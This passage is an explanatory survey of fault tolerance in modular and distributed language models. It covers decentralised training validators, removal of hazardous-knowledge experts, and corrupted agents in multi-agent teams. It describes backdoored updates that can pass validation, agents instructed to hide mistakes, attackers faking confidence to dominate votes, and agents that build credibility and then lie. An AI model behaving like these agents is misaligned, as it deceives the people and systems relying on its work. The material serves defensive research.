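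A program called the validator chose which updates to merge. It tested a sample of them by measuring the model's loss before and after applying each one. It also assigned each participant specific data to train on. If an update helped more on other data than on the assigned data, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score. This makes the copying that the mimic attack relies on easier to detect.

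The software then scaled the updates using their median length, which addresses the weakness in Decoupled DiLoCo's merging rule. With 17 updates of equal length, one bad update makes up only about 6 per cent of the average. But an update that lowers the loss and also plants a backdoor could still pass these tests. The number of rejected updates does not show how common attacks were, because the validator also left out surplus and low-quality work.

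The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 per cent compared with 84.3). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes it as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

When every participant holds a full copy, though, the model can be no larger than the smallest participant's memory allows, as Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B*, a company post about a rival project, points out. Full copies are also expensive. Each Covenant participant needed eight high-end GPUs, which cost about $50 an hour.

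Pluralis, another company, gave each machine only some of the model's layers and assigned several machines to each group of layers, called a stage. Each machine was therefore specialised, but others in its stage could do the same work. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over three weeks. If a machine left, the software sent its work to another machine in the same stage.

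Machines also left while their stage was averaging gradients, and some could average with only 10 per cent of their peers. Pluralis let training continue with these partial averages instead of repeating the averaging. The copies within a stage then began to differ, so the software averaged some of their parameters every five steps. It removed any machine that failed two rounds of averaging in a row. The loss still closely followed that of a centrally trained model. The system offered much less protection against bad contributions, since it only checked that participants were running the right code.

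Corruption is harder to confine in such a system than the machines' narrow roles suggest. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Pluralis, explains that each stage's output is the next stage's input. A bad result therefore passes through honest machines and may become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest machine appears to be at fault. Robust aggregation of gradients does not prevent this, because the bad result has already reached later stages.

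One proposal is to place trusted checkers between stages to compare each machine's output with a running average for its stage. This worked in tests with up to 176 machines. It assumes an honest majority in every stage, so two corrupted machines in a stage of three would break the assumption even if every other machine in the system were honest.

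## Experiments that remove or confine parts of a modular language model

When a machine fails during training, other machines usually hold copies of what it was training. Within a mixture-of-experts model, each expert's parameters normally exist only once, so removing an expert shows how the model divides its work. If performance drops on only one task, the expert specialised in that task and no other expert can replace it. If performance doesn't drop on any task, other experts can do the same work. If it drops on every task, they all depended on that expert.

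Removing a part imitates a crash fault. It also shows how cleanly a developer could cut out a corrupted part after finding it, but not what damage that part would do while still running.

### Why ordinary experts are hard to isolate

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of experts to compare with their own design, EMO. It had 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each layer had 128 experts, with 8 active for each token. The team then tried to keep only the experts needed for each subject in MMLU. They ran a few examples from the subject through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by how strongly the router favoured them, kept the highest-ranked ones and deleted the rest.

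Keeping only the top 32 experts in each layer lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and keeping only the top 16 lowered it by about 15. Neither a more elaborate way of choosing the experts nor further training of the remaining ones prevented the drop.

The model failed this test because texts on every subject need the experts that handle surface features such as prepositions.

A common training technique encourages this pattern. Developers want the model to use all its experts, so they add a penalty when the router favours some of them too much. With n experts, the penalty is proportional to

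n × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If there are four experts and each token uses one, perfectly even use gives 1, and sending everything to one expert gives 4.

Training software often calculates this penalty over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about fungi, the router can keep the penalty low only by spreading them over every expert, so it cannot reserve a few experts for fungi.

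### Making the words of a document share experts

EMO has the same architecture as the ordinary model, but its training makes all the tokens in a document choose from a shared pool of experts:

1. The router scores every expert for every token.
2. The software averages the scores over the document and puts the highest-scoring experts in the pool.
3. Each token chooses its active experts from the pool.

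Suppose the router gives four experts probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for some token. If the document's pool contains only the first two, the router cannot send the token to the third, even though that expert scored highest. The software rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75.

Wang and colleagues calculated the penalty for uneven use of experts over many documents at once, so a document about fungi could use a few experts as long as other documents used the rest. They also picked a random pool size for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with any other.

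Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health, US politics, and film and book reviews, although the training data had no subject labels. Keeping only 32 of the 128 experts lowered the score by about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 3. A single example was enough to choose a suitable set of experts to keep.

The table compares the models with all their experts in place, after training on a trillion tokens and after a shorter run of 130 billion. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

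| Test | Ordinary, 1 trillion | EMO, 1 trillion | Ordinary, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO scored lower than the ordinary model on the same four tests in both runs, so its modularity probably reduces performance slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching the ordinary model.

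For fault isolation, the result means that a model can lose most of the experts it doesn't use for a subject and still perform almost as well on that subject. It doesn't establish that deleting the mathematics experts would remove only mathematical ability, because the experts for different subjects may overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's apps, but did not test this.

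The researchers tried a form of repair by taking out 32 experts, training them further in isolation and putting them back. The complete model improved, but less than the 32 experts had by themselves. A developer might therefore be able to fix one part of such a model without retraining the rest.

### Losing the most important parts

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked the experts that a subject needed most, which is a harsher test than deleting the ones it used least. For each kind of fact, such as the capitals of countries, they found the 100 most important neurons (small computing units inside the experts), then blocked the experts that contained the most of these neurons.

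The study compared two models. Qwen 1.5-MoE has 24 layers and includes shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router chooses. OLMoE has 16 layers and no shared experts. The score is 1 if the model always ranks the right answer first, and a right answer ranked second counts as one half.

| Kind of fact | Qwen, none blocked | Qwen, ten blocked | OLMoE, none blocked | OLMoE, ten blocked |
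|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

OLMoE has about a thousand experts in all, so blocking 1 per cent of them was enough to lower its average score from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen's average fell only from 0.81 to 0.70, but its score on capitals dropped by 44 per cent. A model can therefore tolerate losing experts in most subjects and still depend on a few of them in one. (The paper's abstract says that OLMoE's performance fell by 76 per cent, but its score on capitals fell *to* 0.76, which is a drop of 24 per cent.)

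Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's greater resilience to its shared experts and its depth. The two models differ in both respects and also in their training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

They also tested the role of the shared experts more directly, by counting how often Qwen placed the right answer among its first ten choices. With only the shared experts, it did so 3 per cent of the time, and with only one or two routed experts, it never did. With the shared experts and one routed expert, it did so 82 per cent of the time, close to the 85 per cent it reached in its normal arrangement with four routed experts.

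The shared experts are therefore poor substitutes for the routed ones. They do general work that every question needs, which leaves less for each routed expert to do. Losing a routed expert is then less serious, but every task depends on the shared experts.

Whole models can replace one another more easily. *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combines seven language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For each question, a router selects three of them. One writes the answer, and added layers let it use the internal calculations of the other two.

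With all seven models, the system averaged 60.5 per cent on five tests. Removing any one model, without retraining the system, lowered the average to between 59.1 and 60.0 per cent, and no test score fell by more than about 2 points. Removing the model that specialised in mathematics lowered the GSM8K score only from 72.2 to 71.4 per cent, because a general model was just as good at mathematics. The models had different specialities, but their abilities overlapped enough to provide redundancy.

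### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

EMO lets the division of work emerge by itself, but a developer who wants to confine a particular subject needs more control. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to provide it.

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter used to process it. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a number that depends on the example, usually 1 or 0. A 1 lets the example change the parameters in that part of the network, and a 0 prevents it. In both cases, the whole network still processes the example.

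Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

They then used the method to make language models forget. They added neurons to a small model, trained it on children's stories, and directed what it learned about forests and trees into the added neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

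The obvious alternative is data filtering, or removing the forest stories before training. Filtering worked better when every forest story was labelled, but gradient routing worked better when some were not. The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help the model predict the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network then has fewer errors to correct on these stories, so it has less to learn from them.

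Absorption requires the parts to work together during training. A stricter design, which used completely separate experts for forest stories and other stories, failed unless every forest story had a label. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, which learned about forests by itself.

The method worked less selectively in a model with 700 million parameters. The team directed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one region of the network. Deleting this region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so it harmed general ability more than knowledge of virology. The team then trained the model to repair the damage, and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. After both steps, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

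### One removable module per subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core module and several small auxiliary modules, one for each subject that a developer may want to restrict. An operator can then apply least privilege within a single model, for example by switching on the virology module only for approved researchers.

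GRAM has no learned router. Labels on the training data decide which modules run and which parameters change:

- For general text, the core module runs and learns. Sometimes a random auxiliary module runs and learns as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
- For text on a restricted subject, the core and the matching auxiliary module both run. The auxiliary module always learns, while the core and the other shared parameters learn only with a probability that the developer sets.

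This probability controls the trade-off between competence and leakage. At 0, nothing about virology enters the shared parameters, but the small module must learn everything specific to the subject by itself. At 1, the whole network learns virology, and removing the module may remove little of that knowledge. Roland and colleagues used 0.3 in a test with children's stories and 0.5 in a more realistic one.

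They measured the results with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. The ideal is 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for the others. Even a model with no training data on a subject scores well above 0, because general knowledge of language helps it predict any text.

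In the story test, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. When the developers kept stories about alien encounters and removed those about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines and the filtered model scored 0.65.

The realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to data filtering, both in what it kept and in what it removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects tested, so it took five times as much computation. A single GRAM model with four modules can provide 16 combinations, and switching on several modules at once did not reduce performance.

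A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM when every text had a correct label. It trained a general model and then added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and they offered less protection when labels were missing. When only half of the data was labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, while the adapters and data filtering both scored 0.85.

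Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering. A conventional unlearning method, which changes a finished model's parameters to suppress a subject, lost most of its effect.

Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language, while more of what a large model learns is specific to a subject. However, they trained only one model at each of the largest sizes, and they did not test whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Modules also cannot separate two subjects that depend on the same knowledge, as vaccine research and weapons research partly do.

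### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to control training from the beginning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, present a method called REX for mixtures of experts that have already learned hazardous knowledge:

1. In each layer, the software finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. It copies them to create eight removable experts and weakens the originals.
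2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the removable experts, general text changes only the original ones, and the router learns to keep the two apart.
3. The developer takes out the removable experts and scrambles some of the hazardous knowledge that remains, using an existing unlearning method.
4. The developer puts the removable experts back for later training and takes them out again before releasing the model to the public.

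The table gives the results from before the training in step 4. The biology scores come from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Biology, with the removable experts | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Biology, without them | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| MMLU, original model | 82.4 | 85.0 | 74.3 |
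| MMLU, without the removable experts | 77.2 | 81.0 | 68.7 |

Putting the removable experts back raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, so those experts held the knowledge. In a test on Intern-S2, removing the same number of original experts at random lowered the score by only half a point. The model had lost 8 of its 256 original experts in every layer, so the result also shows how much redundancy an ordinary mixture of experts has.

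Removal also reduced some harmless capabilities. Biology and health make up 15 per cent of MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in the MMLU score. When cybersecurity was the target, removal lowered Gemma 4's scores on cybersecurity and on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by 9.5 points each, so it was not selective between the two in that case. Later training recovered most of the loss in mathematics.

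Jin and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table gives biology scores.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and removing only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Scrambling only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Both | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Scrambling only, then more training | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Both, then more training without the removable experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
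| Both, then more training with them in place before final removal | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Moving and removing the experts left 65 to 84 per cent of the original above-chance accuracy. Much of the knowledge was therefore both in the removable experts and in the rest of the model. This redundancy helps a model keep working after losing an expert, but it also makes knowledge hard to remove.

Scrambling accounts for much of the initial drop, but its effect fades with later training. That training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with no life-science material, yet it restored almost all the hazardous knowledge in two of the models that had only been scrambled. REX kept the scores lower because the removable experts were present during this training. The router continued to send them related text, so they absorbed most of what the model relearned.

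People who download the public model will not have the removable experts. In the test closest to their situation, further training without those experts raised the biology scores to between 56 and 65 per cent. REX therefore confines knowledge much better while the developer controls the training than after outsiders take over.

### Experts that train separately

Confinement is simpler if a subject never enters the rest of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without handing over their data. Each one trains its own expert as follows:

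1. Everyone starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. An organisation makes a copy of the model's expert-sized parts and places it next to the originals, so that it has a small mixture of two experts.
3. It trains only the copy, along with a list of numbers that tells the router when to use it. All the public parameters remain fixed.
4. A coordinator combines the experts and their lists of numbers into one model, without any joint training.

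Each new expert is trained to work with the same fixed public model, which makes it compatible with experts it was never trained with. However, it learns only when to take over from the public model, not when to take over from other experts. A small penalty on the experts' router scores therefore keeps them from taking over too readily.

Shi and colleagues first tested the design with public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The table gives the average score on 24 tasks.

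| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate experts, trained without the fixed public model beside them | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with the router adjusted on public data | 47.8 |
| One mixture of experts trained jointly, same computation | 46.3 |
| One mixture of experts trained jointly, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore did not reduce performance for a given amount of computation, but a joint model that used all the data scored 3.7 points higher. Most of FlexOlmo's advantage over the public model disappeared when the experts were trained without a common standard.

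A data owner can withdraw by deleting its expert and the matching parameters in the router. No other parameters were trained on that owner's data, so the removal is complete. Neither GRAM nor REX can guarantee this. In a larger version with eight experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

While an expert is in the model, some of its data can leak. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of documents from its mathematics data, FlexOlmo closely reproduced the original text for 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on that data.

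The design is better at confining an owner's data than at limiting the harm a dishonest owner can do. Each owner supplies the numbers the router uses to decide which text to send to that owner's expert, so a dishonest owner could choose numbers that bring in far too much text. The expert would then affect tasks unrelated to its subject. This follows from the published design, but the team did not test it. The coordinator could undo the damage by deleting the expert, but would first have to work out which one was responsible.

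### Combining experts without knowing the task mix

A router trained on one mixture of subjects may work badly on another. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a rule for combining fixed experts, which they call a gate, can work for every mixture. "Robust" here means robust to unknown mixtures of honest data, whereas in robust aggregation it means robust to corrupted learners.

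Suppose there are p experts, each trained on its own dataset, and expert k has an error of εₖ on that dataset. The error is a divergence, which is 0 when a model's probabilities match the data exactly. Cortes and colleagues proved that there is a gate whose error on any mixture of the datasets is at most

log(Σₖ exp(εₖ)) − overlap − diversity.

The overlap is large when several experts could have produced the same text. The diversity is large when the mixture contains datasets that differ from one another. Suppose there are four experts with an error of 0.1 each, and text comes equally often from all four datasets:

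| | Four specialists with nothing in common | Four identical generalists |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Overlap | 0 | 1.39 |
| Diversity | 1.39 | 0 |
| Error is at most | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The guarantee is therefore equally good at both extremes of specialisation. It is weaker for the specialists if all the text comes from one dataset, because the diversity is then 0 and the limit rises to 1.49. The gate has no advance information about which dataset will appear, so it has to leave some probability for each of them.

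Cortes and colleagues also argue that separate experts can beat a single model trained on everything, because a single model's average error across the datasets cannot be lower than the diversity of the mixture. But this limit applies to any model, including one with a gate, so a single model and a gated model that both matched the mixture perfectly would have the same average error. Any advantage must therefore come from conflicting data being harder for a single model to learn. In the paper's experiments with Wikipedia, computer code and web text, the modular system outperformed single models when the datasets conflicted strongly.

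The theorem assumes that every expert stays as accurate as it was when the gate was designed. If one of the four specialists became corrupted, the guarantee would no longer hold, and no other expert could correct its answers.

### What the experts still share

All the language models in these experiments have parts outside the experts. The most important are the attention layers, which let each token use information from earlier ones. In EMO, the experts in the first few layers also show little division by subject. A fault in any of these parts can affect every task.

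Li and colleagues measured how much the experts depend on attention. In Qwen 1.5-MoE, they switched off one attention head, one of the many units in an attention layer. The average probability that the router gave to its four chosen experts fell by 54 per cent, and the model's score on factual questions fell by 29 per cent, although every expert was intact. When the team forced the model to use one particular expert regardless of the router, it recovered 85 per cent of its original score, which showed that the knowledge was still present but the model was no longer retrieving it.

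Shared layers also limit what removal can achieve. REX leaves the attention layers unchanged while it moves knowledge between experts, and Jin and colleagues identify those layers as one place where hazardous knowledge survives. In FlexOlmo, every expert relies on the public model's attention layers, so withdrawing an expert cannot remove a flaw in those layers.

Learned routers separate subjects only approximately. After REX trained Intern-S2 to keep biology separate, the router still assigned about 20 per cent of its weight for general text to the removable experts. For hazardous text, the share across the three models was 65 to 76 per cent in biology but only 35 to 47 per cent in cybersecurity, which had less training text. GRAM avoids this problem by letting an operator choose the modules, but the operator has to know in advance which subjects a user needs.

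Even perfect separation would have a cost, because a function that sits in only a few experts disappears when those experts fail.

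## Experiments with faulty members in teams of language-model agents

Agents in a team exchange messages in ordinary language, rather than numbers as experts inside a network do, so researchers can make one agent fail and read how the others respond. In the usual experiment, a program assigns the agents roles and sets which other agents each one can message. The researchers measure how many tasks the team completes before and after they make one or more agents fail.

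The result depends on whether the agents do different jobs or the same one. In a role team, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Each role usually has one agent, as in the ring at k = 1, but the jobs also depend on one another, as in the pin factory. In a peer team, every agent answers the same question and the team combines the answers, as in the ring at k = 12.

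### One faulty agent in six systems

An early study by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems, without warning the other agents. Sometimes the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but hid mistakes in its work. In other tests they left the agent unchanged but intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

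The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging which of two texts is better. There were two systems of each structure:

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Faulty agent | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | The coder | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Several discuss the task and a higher agent reviews their answers | One debater or solver | 5.5% |

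Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the hierarchical systems to the higher agent, which receives several answers to the same sub-task. If they are right, the advantage comes at least partly from redundancy, and a hierarchy with one agent per sub-task might do no better than a chain.

The mix of tasks may also have contributed. Faults lowered performance by 22.6 per cent in programming, 9.9 per cent in arithmetic, 5.4 per cent in judging texts and 4.7 per cent in translation. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, but one of the linear systems and one of the flat systems only wrote programs.

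Without faults, the teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent, and one faulty member could cancel that gain. A faulty member could also do more damage when the agents ran on a better model. Rewriting an agent's instructions lowered performance by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2 points with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to hide its mistakes.

The researchers tested two defences. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's instructions that lets the agent dispute messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects messages. Together, they recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. Both defences correct the content of messages, so neither can work without a message.

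### Replacing a lost role

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) compared several systems when agents stopped at random, and so sent no messages, and when random changes garbled the agents' instructions or output. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in a test of building programs with graphical interfaces. MetaGPT is one of the linear systems that Huang and colleagues tested.

| | No faults | Agents stop | Instructions garbled | Output garbled |
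|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1 | 4.5 | 19.3 | 47.4 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 67.9 |

The Challenger and Inspector helped when the output was garbled, but not when agents stopped. MA-Mesh can also replace an agent:

1. Every message passes through a checker attached to an agent. The checker compares the work of one or more agents, usually colleagues, with what their roles require.
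2. If the work falls short, the checker sends feedback and the agent tries again.
3. If an agent does not reply in time, or keeps failing the check, a separate "meta-agent" creates a new agent with a more precise description of the same role.

When the researchers added these repair steps to MetaGPT's own division of work, the success rate with stopped agents rose from 7.4 to 66.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the repairs rather than from a better division of work.

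Replacement is easy in this kind of team because a role is mostly a set of instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so although the team had only one agent per role, another copy of the model could replace the missing programmer or any other member. An expert module whose parameters exist only once cannot be replaced this way, and neither can an agent that holds private data.

The researchers also tested the system on web development with parts removed and all three kinds of fault present at once. The complete system finished 49.8 per cent of tasks. It finished 17.6 per cent without checks by other agents, 4.1 per cent without replacement, and none without either.

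MA-Mesh detected every agent that had stopped, but only 82 to 84 per cent of those with garbled instructions or output in the graphical-interface test. When an attacker replaced the output with misleading content, it detected 56 per cent of the affected agents, and the success rate fell to 52.1 per cent. The system depends on the checkers and the meta-agent, which the researchers assume never fail.

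A team in which several agents can do the same job still needs software that can tell when one has stopped. In the same study, the score of a team that debated multiple-choice science questions fell from 66.5 to 26.8 per cent when agents stopped at random, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Every member could answer every question, but the system had no way to detect the failures and recover from them.

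### Outvoting a peer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied peer teams in which agents discuss a question for several rounds. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (average of F(p) as p goes from 0 to 1) / F(0).

Suppose a team scores 80 per cent when p is 0, and 76, 70, 55, 30 and 10 per cent as p rises from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Its average accuracy is about 55 per cent, so R is 0.69. A team that scored 10 per cent at every error rate would have an R of 1, so R is of little use without the accuracy.

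In tests on chess questions with 30 randomly connected teams, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. Even when those numbers stayed the same, resilience also depended on how the links were arranged and how the instructions were worded. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrote each agent's instructions using cases where its neighbours had corrected it and cases where they had misled it.

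Random answers are a mild form of corruption because they rarely match one another and come without a persuasive argument. An attacker can do much more harm by sending wrong answers that look reliable.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with an existing method that gives more weight to agents that report higher confidence. In one test on competition mathematics, a team of seven had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always reported complete confidence. When every agent was connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 61.9 per cent before discussion to zero afterwards, because the attacker's vote was in effect the only one that counted.

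Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents report about themselves:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that it scored below its own, starting with the lowest. F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer wants to tolerate.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

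The agents need enough links for information to spread even after each of them has discarded F answers. This requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Otherwise, discarding answers could split the team into groups that never correct each other.

In the hardest test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers on problems from the mathematics competition HMMT. After discussion, the majority answer was right for 93.3 per cent of problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10.0 per cent with the confidence method. However, each honest agent had solved every problem alone, so a plain vote before the discussion would have scored 100 per cent, with at least four of the seven answers right on each problem.

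Discussion can still help when honest agents make mistakes. In a test with smaller models and one attacker, the weak agents improved from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, and the strong ones from 68 to about 71 per cent. The method relies on agents recognising good answers, and an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, in teams of seven or nine.

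Majority voting fails once more than half of the agents are corrupted, but a team can do better if it has another source of information. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested teams of five with three attackers. After each question, an outside model grades the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1. The system estimates each agent's contribution c and updates its credibility:

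new credibility = old credibility × (1 + ηcr),

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, an agent with a credibility of 0.5 that contributed 40 per cent of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.48. The model that combines the answers takes these scores into account.

Credibility scores raised one team's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65 to 75.5 per cent. Most other teams also improved, although one lost 7 points. The method overcomes a corrupted majority because the outside grader supplies information that the vote lacks, so the grader has to be trustworthy. An attacker could also answer honestly until it earned a high score and then start to lie.

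### Replacement compared with voting

Replacement costs less than voting when nothing goes wrong. In MA-Mesh, the agents cost $0.114 to run, and checks and repairs added $0.055, or about half as much again. Running three copies of every agent would add about $0.23, before counting the cost of comparing their answers. Discussion is even more expensive than a simple vote because it takes more calls to a language model. Seven agents using Self-Anchored Consensus for six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

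Voting does not require anyone to identify the faulty agent. A system that replaces faulty agents must first detect the fault, which is easy when an agent has stopped and harder when it is corrupted. By the time the fault is detected, other agents may already have built on the bad work.

Voting also requires answers that the system can compare. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same number, but two correct programs can differ in every line. The system therefore has to use a judge or a set of tests to choose between programs, and it then depends on whichever it uses.

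Neither method helps much if the fault lies in the shared model, because replacements and voters then have the same flaw.

### Teams that make their own mistakes

Teams also fail without any planted fault. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of task, model and structure. They used six sets of tasks, up to nine models and five structures:

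- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, one agent divides the work and reviews the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a central agent and some direct discussion between the others.

All the structures had the same tools and total budget, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

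The effect of adding agents varied widely. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9 per cent with a single agent to 63.1 per cent with a centralised team. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent with independent agents, and every other team structure also did worse than a single agent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because they can study different documents at the same time, but making an object in Minecraft is hard to divide. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the first two jobs took almost no work. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

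Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working. They do not mean that a team failed 17 times as many tasks.

The corresponding measure for failed tasks is

task error factor = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails),

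which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The factor could not be anywhere near 17 on these tasks. In Minecraft, the single agent failed 43.2 per cent of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 2.3. The independent agents failed 83.0 per cent, which gives 1.9. In financial analysis, the centralised team's factor was 0.57, because it failed less often than a single agent.

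The independent teams are also a poor test of redundancy. Several agents may have found the right answer, but the final step did not compare their outputs, so a correct majority could not outvote a mistake.

### How one error spreads through a team

Zhou and colleagues found that more links between agents made peer teams more resilient. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that links can also spread an error to the whole team. The results differ because agents are more likely to believe and repeat a plausible claim than a random answer.

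Xie and colleagues model this much like the spread of a disease. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim. In each round, each agent that has adopted the claim convinces a given reader with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it gives it up with probability δ. In the next round, the probability for agent i is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ)),

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

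In decentralised teams, this model's fitted value of β was 0.37, so an agent that reads the claim from one colleague has a 37 per cent chance of adopting it. If three colleagues repeat the claim, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent. They have the same effect as three independent witnesses, even if they all copied the claim from the same message.

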